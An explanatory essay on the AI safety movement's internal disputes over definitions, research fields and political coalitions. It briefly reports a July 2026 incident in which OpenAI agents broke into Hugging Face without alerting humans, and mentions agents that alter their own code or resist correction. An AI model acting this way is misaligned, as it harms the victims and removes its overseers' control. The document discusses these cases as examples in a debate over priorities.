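# One broad AI safety movement or several narrow ones: coalition-building and infighting over which AI risks come first

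## What could be unified: a definition, a research field or a political coalition

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People who work on it or campaign for it disagree about which harms the term should cover. Some include every harm, from discriminatory hiring software to human extinction. Others reserve the term for catastrophes, especially the risk that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The choice affects which research funders pay for, which laws campaigners ask for and which allies they accept.

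The disagreement reached a much larger public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain and can improve itself. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) printed the posts with replies from colleagues who had stayed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, but said he thought the risk from present models was low. Ghaffary (2026) noted in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics have often dismissed such predictions as marketing. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months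 before his equity vested and no longer gained from a higher valuation.

More than 100 million views followed, along with a public argument in which people who agreed that something was wrong with AI had different problems in mind. The list below follows Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide by Katie McQue for NPR, and adds the political left and the company heads, who have no separate entries there.

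- Accelerationists and the "tech right", among them the investor Marc Andreessen, want faster development and little or no regulation. The tech right adds that the United States must stay ahead of China.
- The populist right worries about jobs, children and the political power of technology companies. Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist, wants slower development, a national regulator and an end to Chinese access to American AI.
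- On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause until scientists have set clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China.
- "Safetyists", such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, want regulation that prevents catastrophe, including human extinction.
- Effective altruists, who belong to a movement for doing as much good as possible with the resources available, share that worry and fund research on it.
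- AI ethicists, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want society to deal with the harm AI already does and to hold companies accountable for it.
- People who see "AI as a normal technology" reject both the utopian and the apocalyptic forecasts and want AI treated as powerful but ordinary.
- The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want limits on a technology they continue to build. On 30 November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a government power to halt development temporarily.

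These groups overlap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded a political fund with Andreessen and another investor to campaign against candidates who favour regulation. But in November he and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued in an essay for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Observers also disagree about how many groups there are. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three on the American right alone.

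### The terms

In its broad sense, AI safety means work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, present or future. In its narrow sense, it means work to prevent AI catastrophes, above all the loss of human control over advanced systems. Both senses are in use, though neither is the original. The phrase once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to Silicon Valley's factions from the time of the first calls for an AI pause. Newspaper readers in 2026 are likely to meet the broad sense. The Straits Times' *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, for example, covers fears ranging from mass unemployment to extinction.

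Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, job loss, fraud and surveillance. For example, if the data used to train job-screening software reflect an employer's past prejudice, the software can go on turning away the same kinds of people.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. AI might create such a risk if, as Coxon fears, systems able to improve themselves develop to the point of refusing commands. He explained this fear in a Wall Street Journal interview relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Some researchers of present harms use the term differently, calling a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community, according to the glossary in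 *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed AI. The name can mislead because ethics ordinarily covers much more. For example, a philosopher who argues that people alive today owe a great deal to future generations is doing ethics, but may well have no connection with this community.

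Some events fit more than one of these definitions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. The attack is a present harm because it had a victim. It is also a small example of the loss of control that worries people who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense.

The quarrel over priorities is about ten years old. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) recounts that in 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford called fears of superintelligence a distraction from real problems, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that experts did not expect it soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote a rebuttal. Seth Baum proposed reconciling the two sides in 2018, as did Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2019. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over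 a paper on the faults of language models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and researchers who study present harms objected to it. In May researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and by September *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023) described three sides rather than two. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for a way to slow development. Coxon resigned that September, and in October the speaker of the New York City Council invited him to testify while the council weighed a package of AI bills.

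### Three proposals under one name

A big tent is a coalition open to people with different reasons for concern about AI. People who argue for or against one may mean a shared definition of safety, a shared research field, or a shared political coalition.

The proposal for a unified definition is that everybody should use "AI safety" in the broad sense. Bristow and colleagues make the main argument for it, which is that if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased system used by the police is by implication not a safety matter, even for the people it harms. The definition has practical effects once an institution has the word in its title. The staff of a government AI safety institute, for example, need to know whether discrimination is part of their job.

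A common research field would mean shared conferences, journals, training and funding, so that people who study biased classifiers and people who study deceptive models know each other's work. Prunkl and Whittlestone already write as if such a field existed, placing everyone from critics of predictive policing to theorists of superintelligence in a single "AI ethics and society" community. They ask its members to state their own assumptions and understand other people's, but not to agree on what matters most.

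A political coalition requires less agreement on ideas than a definition or a research field does, but its members have to support the same measure at the same time. They can do so for unrelated reasons. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, and both called for significant restrictions on AI development, government oversight and corporate accountability. They share no research field, and their alliance doesn't depend on a definition of safety. They even disagree on the remedy, since Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off. Such an alliance could probably support a domestic bill on corporate liability, but it would have trouble with a bill that touched foreign policy.

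Someone can also accept the broad definition and refuse the coalition. A civil rights lawyer might insist that a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition is a safety failure. She might still decline to sign a letter alongside an AI company because she thinks talk of extinction makes the company's product look powerful and draws regulators' attention away from her clients. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics reject bridging the divide, while others would cooperate if people who talk about existential risk acknowledged that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

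A researcher who works on loss of control could welcome fairness researchers at his conference and borrow their methods for auditing models, but still want "safety" to keep its narrow meaning because he thinks a small team with a broad remit will spend its time on whatever is in the news. If a trade union asked him to support a bill on workplace surveillance, he could agree or refuse without contradicting himself.

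Evidence about unifying a definition, a research field or a political coalition does not settle whether the other two can be unified. Frequent citation between researchers on both sides is a good sign for a common field, but a campaigner can learn little from it about votes. Passing a bill with support from Bannon and Sanders does not make the broad definition of safety clearer or more useful. The three do affect one another, since people who meet at conferences find it easier to write joint letters, but someone who argues for "unity" still has to say which kind.

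### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

For much of the past decade writers called the two best-known sides "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone objected that these words combine several different things. One definition they examined, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, identifies near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by how advanced AI would have to be before they arose. The two halves of the definition do not measure the same thing. Prunkl and Whittlestone found four distinctions hidden in the pair of words:

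- capabilities: whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future;
- certainty: whether to study effects that are fairly well understood or ones that are more speculative;
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on another. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could make inequality permanently worse. That question concerns present capabilities and distant impacts, so it fits neither camp, and they suspect that researchers have neglected such questions for that reason. They also point to medium-term questions, such as what particular industries might look like in five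 to ten years if present trends continue.

The labels also obscured what people disagreed about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible at the time, which a survey about dates cannot settle.

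They suggest that the deeper conflict may be between certainty and extremity. The largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative, so a researcher who wants to work on problems that are both large and well understood often has to compromise on one or the other. The computer scientist Andrew Ng chose certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Moral differences also underlie such choices, for example over whether people alive today, or the worst off among them, have a special claim to help.

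Events since 2020 have made the labels "near-term" and "long-term" less accurate. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next ten years, and Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Whether or not they are right, the danger they describe is not long-term in any ordinary sense. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias and inequality, usually called near-term problems, will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that people can use "near-term" to suggest that others are short-sighted and "long-term" to compliment themselves.

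### Two camps as stereotypes

Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps themselves are partly imaginary, in which case better names would not help much. They describe caricatures of two camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment, after the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In the caricatures, people in the Ethics camp care about social harms, which they trace to prejudice and inequality, and think the excitement about AI is unjustified. People in the Alignment camp are motivated by effective altruism, believe the excitement, and care about extinction, which they treat as a technical problem.

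Members of each supposed camp disagree among themselves about whether intelligence can be measured, whether companies profit from talk of extinction and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. The political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Accelerationists, security professionals, start-up investors and people outside the rich countries fit neither camp. The two camps also share some views. They doubt the companies' commitment to responsibility, support many of the same policies and fear that design flaws will become harder to reverse the longer they stay in place.

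Bristow and colleagues accept that the differences are real, and think the root disagreement may be about probability. People close to Alignment expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control, while people close to Ethics consider this negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Alignment research tends to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while Ethics research gives priority to people who already carry most of the burden.

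Bristow and colleagues base their case on a reading of papers, articles and posts, not on a survey. They present their claim that opponents of bridge-building are a minority as a belief. Even an inaccurate stereotype can shape behaviour if people use it to choose their colleagues and enemies, and Bristow and colleagues themselves warn that the caricature could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Frames and frame disputes

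The four distinctions leave out blame, a part of the quarrel that scholars of social movements cover with the concept of a frame. A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what should be done. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who did much to develop the idea, treat framing as work that campaigners do, since the same facts can usually support more than one account.

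Coxon frames the problem as a race to build AI that improves itself, holds the companies in the race responsible, and proposes government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. An AI ethicist could look at the same companies and frame the problem as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, hold the firms that sell and use the systems responsible, and propose making them answer for the damage. Some people think the two sides could cooperate because both blame the companies. But Coxon's frame relies on the claim that the technology is becoming extremely powerful, which many researchers of present harms regard as the industry's own advertising.

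A frame dispute is a quarrel within a movement over which frame to adopt. Members may differ over the diagnosis or the remedy, or agree on both and argue about which presentation will persuade the public. Andreessen, who dismisses fears of extinction as overblown, is an opponent of the people who hold them, so their disagreement is not a frame dispute. The quarrel between safetyists and AI ethicists is harder to classify. Someone who thinks they belong to one movement will see a frame dispute, which negotiation might settle. A critic who thinks they never had a common cause will see two movements competing for the same attention and consider appeals to unity irrelevant.

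## The case for one broad movement

People who want one broad movement argue that the two sides have a common cause, because the same companies, working under the same weak rules, produce both kinds of harm. Some argue that the word "safety" already covers every harm, so a movement for AI safety should too. Campaigners tend to stress the movement's size, because a small group of experts is unlikely to beat a rich industry without allies. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

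### Shared causes and remedies

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on AI that might transform the world. He thought this was the wrong way to divide people, because both camps include some with little interest in how AI affects society. Some futurists hope to build a machine with human-level intelligence because AI researchers have long dreamed of doing so. Many presentists think their job is to improve the technology and leave its social effects to others.

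Baum proposed regrouping everyone into "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think they should develop it for its own sake. He tried the idea out by rewriting a passage from Crawford's 2016 article that treated fear of superintelligence as a distraction. In his version, celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph distracts from problems that range from discrimination and unsafe medical products to a possible threat to humanity's existence.

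Societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most, and Baum expected that to continue. But he thought they could cooperate in several ways without either side giving anything up:

- They could make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job. Baum would start with near-term problems, which researchers find easier to take seriously. He expected the habit to last, so that people who now worry about medical software would still worry when software became far more capable.
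- They could work on technical problems that arise in any AI system. Baum's example was a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm by Dario Amodei and several colleagues. Amodei said the problems mattered for near-term and long-term AI alike, and that people from both camps had praised the paper.
- They could help governments to hire people who understand AI and to set up institutions to govern it. Officials who had learned the subject from self-driving cars would be better prepared for harder cases.

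The plan to change researchers' habits depends on predicting what they will do when their employers are racing each other. Baum pointed out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have lasted, but that is weak evidence for such a prediction.

A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They gave each side a selfish reason to read the other's work. People who worry about the long term should follow present debates because today's policies and collaborations could affect what happens much later. People who work on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

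Baum's case was mostly about researchers. In 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4, some effective altruists made a more political case. They began by observing that AI systems harm people only because developers choose to build them and somebody chooses to use them. A few companies make the most important of these decisions, and hardly anyone outside them has a say.

On this view, people who want to prevent harm should want more public control over AI companies whether today's models are forerunners of superintelligence or "stochastic parrots", a term that Gebru and her co-authors used for programs that string words together without understanding them. If the models are parrots, the companies are selling unreliable products and using talk of superintelligence to excuse the damage, and if they are forerunners, the companies are risking everyone's lives. People who disagree about superintelligence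 can argue about it separately and still support the same measures, such as slower research, liability for harmful outputs, competition law and limits on computing power.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this account well, since people from both camps could ask OpenAI to test securely and report incidents promptly.

Other harms fit less well. Suppose a small contractor with no part in the race to build superintelligence sells a city software that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud. Neither a pause in training the largest models nor a ban on discriminatory benefit software would address both this harm and the risks of superintelligence.

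How dangerous people think AI is also affects which remedy they want. A wind farm may be worth building even though it kills some birds. Someone who sees AI's harms this way will want companies to reduce them and perhaps compensate victims, but has no obvious reason to want the technology stopped. The political argument is therefore strongest among people who already think the present course is too dangerous, for whatever reason.

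### What "safety" already covers

Bristow and colleagues objected to the narrow definition of safety because of what it implies about victims of bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad definition on other grounds. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They expect many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but they think the same researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

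Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what purpose a concept serves and which version of it would serve that purpose best. They give the concept of AI safety two purposes. It should explain why the research that people already call AI safety forms a single field, and it should help reduce the harm AI causes. They compare their definition with one that covers only catastrophes from future systems and one that covers only work using the methods of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and managing hazards in engineered systems.

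They argue that their definition explains the field better, starting from the premise that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers who make models resist malicious inputs, or who work out what happens inside them, can apply the results to small harms and large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss that connection. The engineering definition is flawed in a different way, because it excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to act against people, which has been central to AI safety.

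To show that their broad definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each of the three definitions. Under the broad definition, the community chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows how to prevent it. A community that cared only about future catastrophes would automatically pass over some useful projects and knowledgeable people.

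Limiting AI safety to future systems would also create odd gatekeeping. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that claimed its results would carry over to future systems would count as doing safety research. And a company could talk about the safety of future systems while resisting effective regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social harms and research on catastrophes should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to projects that never mention catastrophe.

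Harding and Kirk-Giannini's weakest premise is that a broadly defined field would choose its projects on merit. A definition determines which projects are eligible, but people still have to rank them, and they might do so by expected harm, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope, or by what is in the news. A narrow field also needn't leave other harms unstudied, because other fields can study them, just as cardiologists leave cancer to oncologists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that hospitals pay for both specialties, whereas politicians and donors interested in "AI safety" may listen only to people who carry that label.

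They also answer the worry that research on catastrophes would lose out. They say it would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, which they suspect it does not. Someone who puts the chance of extinction as high as Hubinger does would expect that it does, and could accept the broad definition without agreeing to move any money.

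Even the broad definition leaves out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think questions about power and legitimacy, such as who is entitled to use AI to make decisions about other people, do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. They say accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people AI has already harmed. Their definition is therefore awkward to combine with the political argument, in which unaccountable power is the central problem.

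In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published safety research. They worried that equating AI safety with existential risk might exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions and mislead the public about the field. They also feared it would lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

One literature review searched two databases of academic papers for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, then followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. It kept 383 of the 2,783 papers found and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that make a system fail. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that alter their own code or resist correction, and included the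 few papers directly about existential risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and that the field should welcome people with different motives. They also support further research on existential risk.

Their method favoured this result to some extent. Engineers have long used the word "robust" for systems that cope with bad data, so a search for it was bound to find many such papers. The search ended in November 2023 and, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed and all discussion on online forums, where some communities do much of their thinking about AI safety.

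The variety they found is also mostly in engineering problems. A paper on software that copes with mislabelled pictures, for example, concerns neither extinction nor discrimination. The review is good evidence that published safety research was never only about extinction, but weaker evidence that fairness researchers and people who study loss of control already share a field.

### Numbers

Campaigners worry more about how few of them there are than about definitions. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, the political fund that Brockman supports, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

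People who worked on AI safety in the narrow sense had long preferred private meetings with officials and executives, because publicity might encourage somebody to build the systems they feared. Bostrom's bestselling book on superintelligence, for example, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But gains made in private can be easy to reverse. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI included transparency rules for developers, and Trump rescinded it.

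Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, came to a similar view in a 2025 report. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the report's finding that most advocacy had stayed among insiders, and its suggestion that social movements may be well suited to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks the climate movement can contain many groups and tactics because its members agree on one goal, slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure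 whether people with different worries about AI could agree on anything comparable. Screenwriters who strike over AI clauses in their contracts have little in common with researchers who write about superintelligence.

PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Felix de Simone, its organising director, said that people may join for a variety of reasons, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions. An illustrator who has lost her commissions could therefore belong to the same branch as a physicist who fears extinction, but the group would probably not admit a man who objects to a data centre near his house and would drop the objection if the company paid for new power lines.

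Other advocates in 2026 wanted campaigners to begin with jobs, children or data centres and bring in extinction later. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his own main concern but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach it. He describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school, nobody knows what the teenage son does on ChatGPT, and the daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to take up all of these worries. McCoy calls such complaints symptoms, and thinks their shared cause is a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

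Opponents of data centres may be the most useful allies available. Advocates count more than 800 local groups in 49 American states. They contrast PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town. The petition collected more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, residents who can stop a building project have a power that PauseAI lacks. Companies need data centres to train large models, so these residents may slow the industry whether or not they care about superintelligence.

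They may also slow it very little if the company builds elsewhere, and many would be satisfied with lower electricity bills. The two groups do not always agree on the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gave the example of how much water data centres use.

Advocates hope that laws written for familiar harms will later cover less familiar ones. Independent audits and compulsory incident reports could help with both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself and a model that evades its developers' control. One precedent they cite is Britain's Online Safety Act. Campaigners pressed for action after the death of a girl who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, and ministers have since extended the law to AI chatbots. But social networks and chatbots are both products that the public uses, so extending the law to the training of models inside a company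 would be a much larger step.

### A council of 100 members

A broad movement helps when two groups have a majority together but not separately. In a hypothetical council of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty members want a law against present harms such as discriminatory hiring software, another 30 want a law to prevent AI catastrophes, and the remaining 40 oppose both. If each group proposes its own bill and votes against the other's, both bills fail by 30 votes to 70. If the two groups write a joint bill, it passes by 60 to 40.

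The joint bill may also drive supporters away. Some members who care about hiring software might refuse to vote for anything that mentions extinction, and some who fear extinction might dislike the rules on hiring. The coalition can lose at most 9 of its 60 members and still have the 51 votes it needs to pass the bill. For groups of other sizes, the limit is their combined votes minus 51. A third group of 10 members would raise it to 19, as long as its arrival drove nobody else out. Lobbyists could defeat the original coalition by winning over any 10 of its members.

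The example assumes that the 40 opponents never change their minds. Suppose 21 of them dislike regulation in general but are frightened of an AI that nobody can control. A bill about catastrophes alone could then pass with 51 votes, and its supporters would not need the other group. The two groups could also keep their bills separate and promise to vote for both. That avoids muddling the issues, but whichever group gets its law first might be tempted to break its promise, a risk that a joint bill removes.

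The count also doesn't measure how hard members will fight for a bill, and some will give up easily. McCoy wants to put the people AI affects most at the centre of the movement because he expects them to fight hardest. Transformer lists some who are largely absent from AI safety, including graduates who cannot find work, women whose faces appear in fake pornography, and content moderators in Nairobi. If McCoy is right, a broad coalition gains determination as well as votes. But allies who care deeply about one part of a bill may be quick to trade away another.

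Finally, the bill's sponsors may change it to keep everyone's support. If they replaced a power to shut down dangerous models with a request for voluntary reports, they might keep all 60 votes but give the members who fear catastrophe very little. The commentator Anton Leicht fears a similar result from an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's complaints and loses sight of existential risk. Advocates of breadth can answer that those 30 members would get nothing alone. A weak rule is usually better than none, unless it persuades the council that the problem has been solved.

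### Shared causes without shared priorities

A coalition that agreed on who was to blame would still have to decide what to do first. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session. A foundation that can afford one more research team has to choose between testing hiring software and studying whether models deceive their testers, and knowing that the same few companies are behind both problems does not help it choose.

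Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some people who focus on long-term problems think these dwarf any near-term concern. Baum explains that if future people count as much as people alive now, and could far outnumber them, then even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a large injustice today. His example is software that leads American courts to sentence black defendants more harshly, a serious injustice that may have little effect on humanity's distant future. He finds it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racism, that all lives matter equally, also leads some futurists to ignore racial bias.

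People who reason this way compare the danger from advanced AI with nuclear war or global warming, and rarely with biased software. An effective altruist asked to fund work on present harms will want to know whether the money would do more good there than it would if spent on mosquito nets. She might still choose the nets even if she agreed with everything said about the power of AI companies.

Advocates of a broad movement can partly answer this by saying that they want a political alliance, not a common budget. Each group could keep its own research and donors and join the others for a few public campaigns. Some measures would also serve everyone. For instance, a law requiring companies to let outsiders test their models would help both people who look for discrimination and people who look for deception. The two groups might disagree about which tests to run, but they could run both kinds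 with enough money and staff. If a regulator could afford only one kind, the alliance would come under strain.

The foundation could also fund work on present harms to win allies. That might be a sensible use of its money, but the allies may resent the foundation if they learn it cares mainly about their votes.

A group can take the whole range of risks seriously and still put present ones first. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term dangers seriously. But it objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence while highly capable models already need urgent governance, and it focuses its own work on the present and near future. Campaigners who fear extinction could probably work with AlgorithmWatch on rules for existing models, but the two sides would find it harder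 to agree that a ban on superintelligence should come first.

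## The case for a narrow message about extinction

Campaigners whose first priority is banning superintelligence have a reason to keep other harms out of their message, even if they take those harms seriously. They think governments must understand the danger of extinction before they will act strongly enough to prevent it. That danger is hard to explain, and in the campaigners' view, listing AI's other harms makes it harder.

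### Understanding before votes

This argument came up in 2026, when people who work on AI safety in the narrow sense were discussing whether to protest alongside groups with other complaints. It starts from the remedies. On this view, the policies that would substantially reduce the danger are drastic. One example is a rule that no private individual may own more than eight GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Another is an agreement with China to pause development of the most capable models. Politicians will not adopt anything so costly just because a large crowd is unhappy about AI. They would need a fairly accurate picture of the situation:

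- AI models are steadily becoming more capable.
- The leading companies really are trying to build superintelligence, and do not merely use the word to sell chatbots.
- They intend to have AI systems improve themselves, and look increasingly likely to succeed.
- Nobody knows a reliable way to control or shape the motives of a superhuman system.
- Every company and country is under pressure to beat its rivals, so slowing down requires international agreement.

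People who describe an AI system that could automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents find that listeners picture today's chatbot with fewer mistakes. Even some employees of AI companies do this. Someone who pictures a better chatbot may ask for age limits and warning labels, but will find a treaty with China absurd. Talking about biased hiring software in the same speech makes this misunderstanding more likely.

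In the hypothetical council of 100 members, the two groups of 30 could pass a joint bill. But if someone then proposed a pause in training the largest models, the proposal might get only 30 votes, because the members who joined over hiring software have no particular reason to support it. Its supporters would need 21 more votes, which could come only from people convinced that the danger is real. On the narrow view, campaigners should have spent their time persuading those 21 members.

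Proponents of a narrow message would favor a broad movement if someone had already worked out effective, politically feasible policies that needed only a bigger coalition to pass. A person who believes that compulsory testing and liability would greatly reduce the risk of extinction should therefore prefer a broad movement. Studies of campaigning cannot settle whether these measures would reduce the risk that much, because that is a question about AI itself.

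Governments do sometimes take drastic measures on technology they barely understand. Few of the legislators who ratified treaties on nuclear weapons could have explained how a nuclear weapon works. But they knew what one had done to Hiroshima, and there is no comparable example for superintelligence.

The claim that talking about other harms makes extinction risk harder to understand is weaker than the rest of the argument, because it rests on the experience of people who have tried to explain the danger. It also doesn't apply to every present harm. Campaigners can use the attack on Hugging Face to explain loss of control, because the agents did something nobody had asked them to do. The argument for a narrow message excludes only harms that have no connection to loss of control.

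### Conflationary alliances

Some people who want a narrow message also worry that a broad coalition would depend on its members misunderstanding one another. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls this a conflationary alliance, in which people unite around a word that they understand differently, often without realising it (*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, 2023).

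Critch's original example was the word "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018 he had long, informal conversations about it with dozens of people, mostly academics in fields such as mathematics and AI. He asked whether they were conscious and how they could tell. If they answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness", he pressed them to describe the process in enough detail that he could, in principle, check whether another mind had it.

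He remembered about thirty of these conversations and listed 17 different answers. About three people meant the ability of one part of the mind to examine another, about three meant a sense of purpose, two meant pleasure and pain, and one meant the sense of balance. When he told people what others had said, more than 80 per cent seemed surprised.

Nearly all of them valued whatever they had described, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Critch concluded that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each extra meaning brings in the people who care about that meaning. Members of an alliance that lasts will resist attempts to define its word, because a clear definition would split them into factions. The resistance may be deliberate or just a habit. In one of his invented dialogues, Bob tells Alice not to eat pork because pigs are conscious. Alice replies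 that scientists have not agreed on what consciousness is and that she believes it is unique to humans, and she keeps eating.

The interviews are poor evidence about consciousness. Critch took few notes and worked from memory. One later reviewer voted against the post because of its method, although he thought the concept valuable. Another critic pointed out that "awareness" and "experience" may be what most people mean by consciousness, in which case Critch created much of the variety by refusing to accept those answers.

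Critch mentioned only in passing that people might also be using "safety" in several senses, and said he did not want to debate it there. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series of posts, he added that big-tent politics tends to produce alliances of this kind, though not necessarily.

Suppose a minister promises £100 million for AI safety, and a researcher who studies loss of control, a parents' group and a civil rights lawyer all praise her. She spends the money on stopping chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers. The parents have what they wanted, but the researcher has helped to fund work on a different problem. The researcher may now struggle to get money for work on loss of control, because the government thinks it has already paid for safety. The three supporters would have disagreed from the start if the minister had explained what she meant by safety.

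But a term can cover many things without misleading anyone. "Crime" includes both burglary and fraud, and people who campaign against crime understand that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety is broad in the same way. People who share it may disagree about which harm is worst, but they mean the same thing by "AI safety".

Critch allows for such alliances. He tries not to build an alliance on a conflated word unless he is willing to say openly that its members may mean different things by it, and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. Bannon and Sanders meet a similar standard, since neither could think the other shares his politics, but the minister's supporters do not, because none of them asked what the others meant.

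### Losing the name

Some people who fear extinction complain that others have taken the name "AI safety" from them. They say they were already using it for their work when eminent scientists began to support their arguments, and that groups worried about misinformation and biased algorithms then adopted the name and the authority that came with it.

Many of the original users switched to "AI alignment", but outsiders adopted that name too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligence, then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism". He hoped the name would not appeal to people with smaller worries, but it appealed to almost no one. Critch preferred milder terms, and wrote in a forum comment that he had spent about five years promoting "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" (the "x" means "existential"). People who share these fears still have no agreed name for themselves.

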